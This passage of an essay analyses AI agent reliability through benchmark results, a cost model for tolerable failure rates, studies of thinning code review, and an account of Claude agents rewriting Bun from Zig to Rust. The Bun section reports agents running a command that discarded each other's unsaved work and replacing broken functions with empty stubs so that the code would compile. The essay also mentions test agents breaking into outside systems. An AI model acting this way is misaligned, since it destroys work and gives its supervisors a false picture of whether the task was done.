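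The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then had a language model reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. They also made the agents' tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

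They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Their first draft used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its published range of 30% to 75% was too low. The table uses the corrected figures from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

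| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range across all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Accuracy kept when tasks are reworded | 83% | 90% | 76–96% |
| Chance of being more confident in a success than in a failure | 57% | 54% | 54–75% |
| Overall reliability score | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.87 |

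The most accurate agent's consistency score of 0.85 means it got mixed results on between 16% and 23% of the tasks. That is too many for unattended work, but it is much better than failing at random. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score only about 0.49 on average. Most of the most accurate agent's failures were therefore on particular tasks, which a company might learn not to give it. Consistency isn't always good, though, since the least accurate agent scored 0.80 mainly by failing the same tasks every time.

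Rewording the tasks would reduce the most accurate agent's success rate from 80% to about 72%. Most of the newest agents handled reworded airline requests well, but several did much worse on reworded GAIA tasks. The researchers think this is because an airline system allows only a few sensible actions, whereas slightly misreading a web research task can send an agent on a different search.

The confidence scores are more worrying, because an agent's supervisors, like a driverless car's remote staff, rely on the software to recognise when it needs help. The most accurate agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. An agent like this would interrupt its supervisors about work it had done correctly and let many of its mistakes through. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success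 rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they got wrong.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix these problems. Smaller models were often at least as consistent, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

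If we treat the distance from a perfect score as a failure rate, the most accurate agent is 0.62 nines ahead of the least accurate one in tasks completed, but only 0.32 nines ahead in overall reliability. So reliability rose about half as fast as accuracy. However, the overall score also penalises an agent for taking its steps in a different order or for varying in cost, which many customers wouldn't care about, so it may understate how much more useful the agents have become. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each.

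Like Karpathy, Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They estimate that agents need three to five nines of accuracy before they can do high-stakes work unattended, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They mention, but don't believe, a straight-line projection of their results that reaches perfect reliability in three years. Their data can't show how much effort the later nines will take, because even the most accurate agent completed only 80% of its tasks, short of the 90% needed for the first nine.

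## Can mistakes in software and office work be caught and undone?

An agent that completes only 80% of its tasks can still save a lot of work if someone can easily find and fix the other 20%. The third premise of Karpathy's argument is that mistakes in valuable knowledge work can do as much damage as mistakes in driving.

### Why a driving mistake costs so much

Driving has four features that make failures serious. The car has to act before anyone can review its decision. If the decision is wrong, the harm usually follows within a second or two, too soon for anyone to step in. Nobody can undo an injury. And the injured person is often a pedestrian or another driver, who never agreed to rely on the software.

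Even driving needs fewer nines of reliability when one of these features is missing. For example, a Waymo that has stopped behind a delivery van can wait for advice.

A draft memo has none of the four features. A wrong figure does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the reader can send the memo back. This no longer holds if the company acts on the agent's text without reading it, for example by refusing a loan.

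Engineers can review and test a change to production code, the code of a service that people already use, for days before releasing it. If the change breaks something, they can often restore the previous version quickly. But a faulty change can harm the service's users before it is caught, and restoring the old version doesn't undo a leak of their personal data.

When an agent pays invoices, the company can hold each payment overnight and compare it with the original order. Once the money has gone, a regular supplier will probably return a double payment, but a criminal who sent a fake invoice won't. The company that chose to use the agent bears most of the loss, which it can limit by capping what the agent may pay.

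Advising a patient is the closest of these jobs to driving. The patient usually can't judge the advice, may act on it within minutes, and may suffer permanent harm. A doctor can check a letter before it goes out, but not every sentence of a live conversation. But a lot of medical advice is about things like when to arrive for a blood test, where a mistake wastes little more than a morning.

### When 95% success is enough

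A simple formula shows how much these differences matter. Let *s* be the money a company saves each time an agent does a task unattended, *L* the average cost of a mistake, and *h* the failure rate of the person who would otherwise do the task. The agent is worth using if its failure rate is below *h* + *s* ÷ *L*, where *s* ÷ *L* is the number of extra mistakes per task that the saving can pay for.

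The amounts in the table are invented. For code, the table assumes that 999 mistakes in 1,000 cost $500 each to find and reverse, and that the other one costs $10 million. For medical advice, it assumes that one mistake in 20 kills the patient, and that each death is a loss of $10 million.

| Task | Saving per task | Average cost of a mistake | Extra mistakes the saving can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
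| Draft a memo | $50 | $100 | 1 in 2 |
| Change production code | $200 | $10,500 | 1 in 53 |
| Pay an invoice | $5 | $500 | 1 in 100 |
| Advise a patient | $30 | $500,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

An agent with a 95% success rate is easily good enough for the memos, because it saves $50 per memo and its mistakes cost an average of $5. The same success rate is far too low for invoices, where the agent would save $5 per invoice and its mistakes would cost an average of $25.

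But the company could use the current agent with an automatic check that compares each payment with the original order. If the check catches nine in ten of the wrong payments, the loss falls to $2.50 per invoice, and the agent is worth using if the check costs less than another $2.50. The check must be independent of the agent, because even accurate agents can be poor at recognising their own mistakes.

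For the patient, even 99.99% reliability may be too low. One mistake in 10,000 conversations costs an average of $50 per conversation, which is more than the $30 saved. The agent would still be worth using if the nurse it replaced made such mistakes more than about once in 25,000 conversations, which is quite possible. A hospital would have to estimate how often nurses make these mistakes, much as Waymo had to estimate how often human drivers crash.

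### What has happened at companies that use AI to write code

Most of the evidence from real work is about software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

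These figures don't measure how often Claude was wrong, or how well it would perform without the engineers who still direct and review its work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data on mistakes, from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output with AI within a year, and chose to measure output in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged.

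The company reached that point in ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But part of the rise was a general trend at the company. After allowing for that trend, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

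The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one didn't rise, as it should have if the agents' code had been much worse. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. But bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

This is fairly good evidence that AI didn't cause a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence about rare and expensive failures, because engineers reverse only the mistakes they notice. He and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't include security holes nobody has found.

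Reviewers were also looking less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If those shares apply to the average developer, the number of pull requests without human review rose from about two per developer per month to 14. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Since there were twice as many pull requests, reviewers were commenting on roughly as many as before and letting the rest through without comment.

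Code review seems to be getting less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run large AI projects. Colleagues there reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no sign of AI use, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. The drop for the rest means that either reviewers had become less thorough with all code or AI had written more of the code than anyone could detect.

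Open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, have even less review. In the data behind *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The share was 61% for the half of contributors who owned the most of a project's code and 87% for those who owned none of it, although newcomers' work would seem to need more checking. Many of these projects may be small enough that a mistake hardly matters, but the figures show that people don't always review AI's work even when they have time.

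### Why more code hasn't meant much more software

Checking has become the slow part of the job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are small batches of saved changes, rose by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases, the finished versions people can install.

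Demirer and colleagues think the human work of reviewing and releasing code is holding back the rest of the process. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code AI helps write and the human work that follows. That is low, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

A one-stage version of the model shows how little output rises when the amount of code grows but human checking doesn't. Output is (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3), where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the amount of human checking. Both start at 1 and have equal weight. If *X* doubles while *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%.

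Software may face another obstacle after release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several large app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise. Either many of the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the results may be better.

So the forecast can still be partly right even if the third premise is wrong about how much harm mistakes do. If people have to catch an agent's mistakes, their time limits how much the agent can produce. Companies can remove that limit by reviewing less, but then they need agents with the very high reliability that the "march of nines" describes.

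Longer tasks also still need human help. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents needed intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed successfully. They therefore completed fewer than half of such tasks alone, a reliability of less than 0.3 nines. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, like a nervous test driver's takeovers. The agents were clearly useful anyway, because research leaves time for someone to step in.

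### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a programming language called Zig. He wanted to switch to Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects many of the memory mistakes that kept making Bun crash. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026.

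Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and that the computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He has an interest in the story because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The final change added just over a million lines, too many for any reviewer to read properly, so Sumner relied on several kinds of checks. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. During the full translation, one copy of Claude rewrote each file and two more looked for mistakes. Those two saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the program would release the same memory twice, a mistake the compiler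 had accepted.

The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list. After that, the Rust code had to pass Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked as well on the Rust version as on the old one. They were also written before the agents started, so an agent's misunderstanding of its task could not have affected them. Sumner made sure that all the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

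The agents still needed supervision. About two minutes into the first full run, they began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, and one ran a command that discards it. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the broken functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. He usually responded by changing the agents' instructions and running them again, so one correction could prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files.

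Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after it had passed every test, but he wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Anthropic began using it in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison checked this independently by looking in his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the number of a Bun version that was not yet public.

By July the Bun team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one, and had fixed them all. One came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects had more than that. A million checks had missed this error, which is the kind of rare case that delayed self-driving cars.

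The agents introduced 19 regressions in 535,496 lines, or about one per 28,000 lines. That is about four and a half nines if each line counts as an attempt, but if the whole program is the attempt, the agents failed the first time. The result was acceptable because the old version was still available and the team could correct each regression with an update. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one, so users will probably have fewer problems overall.

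Few jobs are as easy to check as this one. Bun's engineers could check almost anything the new program did against the old one, and they had already spent years writing tests. A company that asks an agent for entirely new software has no old program to compare it with and no existing tests. Bun is good evidence that strong checks can make up for unreliable agents, but not that most companies have strong enough checks.

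### Mistakes that reach millions of people

An update can't undo the leak of Social Security numbers that Karpathy worries about, which could harm millions of people at once.

In the production code example, if the one mistake in 1,000 that does great damage costs $1 billion instead of $10 million, the average cost of a mistake rises from $10,500 to about $1 million. The $200 saving then covers only one extra mistake in 5,000. The agent needs two more nines of reliability, even though the other 999 mistakes in every 1,000 cost the same as before.

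A company would also struggle to learn from experience which version of the sum applies to it. It would have a 37% chance of making 1,000 mistakes without a disaster, and if it did, it might conclude that its agents were safe. Agents can also harm outsiders before they go on sale. In 2026, AI agents that companies were still testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems.

Human programmers have also leaked personal data, but companies still let them write code. Companies limit who can see the data, test each change, and often release it to a small share of users first, so they don't have to rely on each programmer being right 99.99% of the time. A fault found in a trial with 1% of users never reaches the other 99%. The same precautions work for agents. Patel worries that agents write code so much faster than people, but that is partly a reason to use more precautions.

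These precautions work much less well against faults that stay hidden. A security hole can go unnoticed whether the code reaches 1% of users or all of them, and an automated reviewer based on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. Karpathy is therefore right about software that guards money, personal data or essential services. He is less convincing about production code in general, where some mistakes are as minor as a wrongly coloured button.

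### Which jobs are like driving

Live medical advice resembles driving, as does any job in which an agent controls machinery or handles an emergency while people wait, because nobody has time to check the agent's decisions and the harm may be permanent. Code that protects personal data also resembles driving. There is time to review it, but a failure can do irreversible harm to millions of strangers. Karpathy's third premise seems right for all of this work.

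The self-driving precedent seems wrong for drafting, research and internal analysis, as long as someone reads the result before acting on it. It is also wrong for most software that has good tests and is easy to roll back. It fits some invoice payments but not others. An agent that pays small amounts to regular suppliers can be allowed a few mistakes, while one that can send a million dollars to a new account needs to be extremely reliable or have a person approve the payment.

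Companies can also change a job to make it less like driving, whereas road users can't change a busy junction. They can hold payments overnight, let an agent draft emails but not send them, or block its access to customer records. Each precaution slows the work or costs money, so managers will be tempted to drop it when the agent seems to be doing well. If nobody checks the work, the job loses one of its main differences from driving. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from two in five to one in five.
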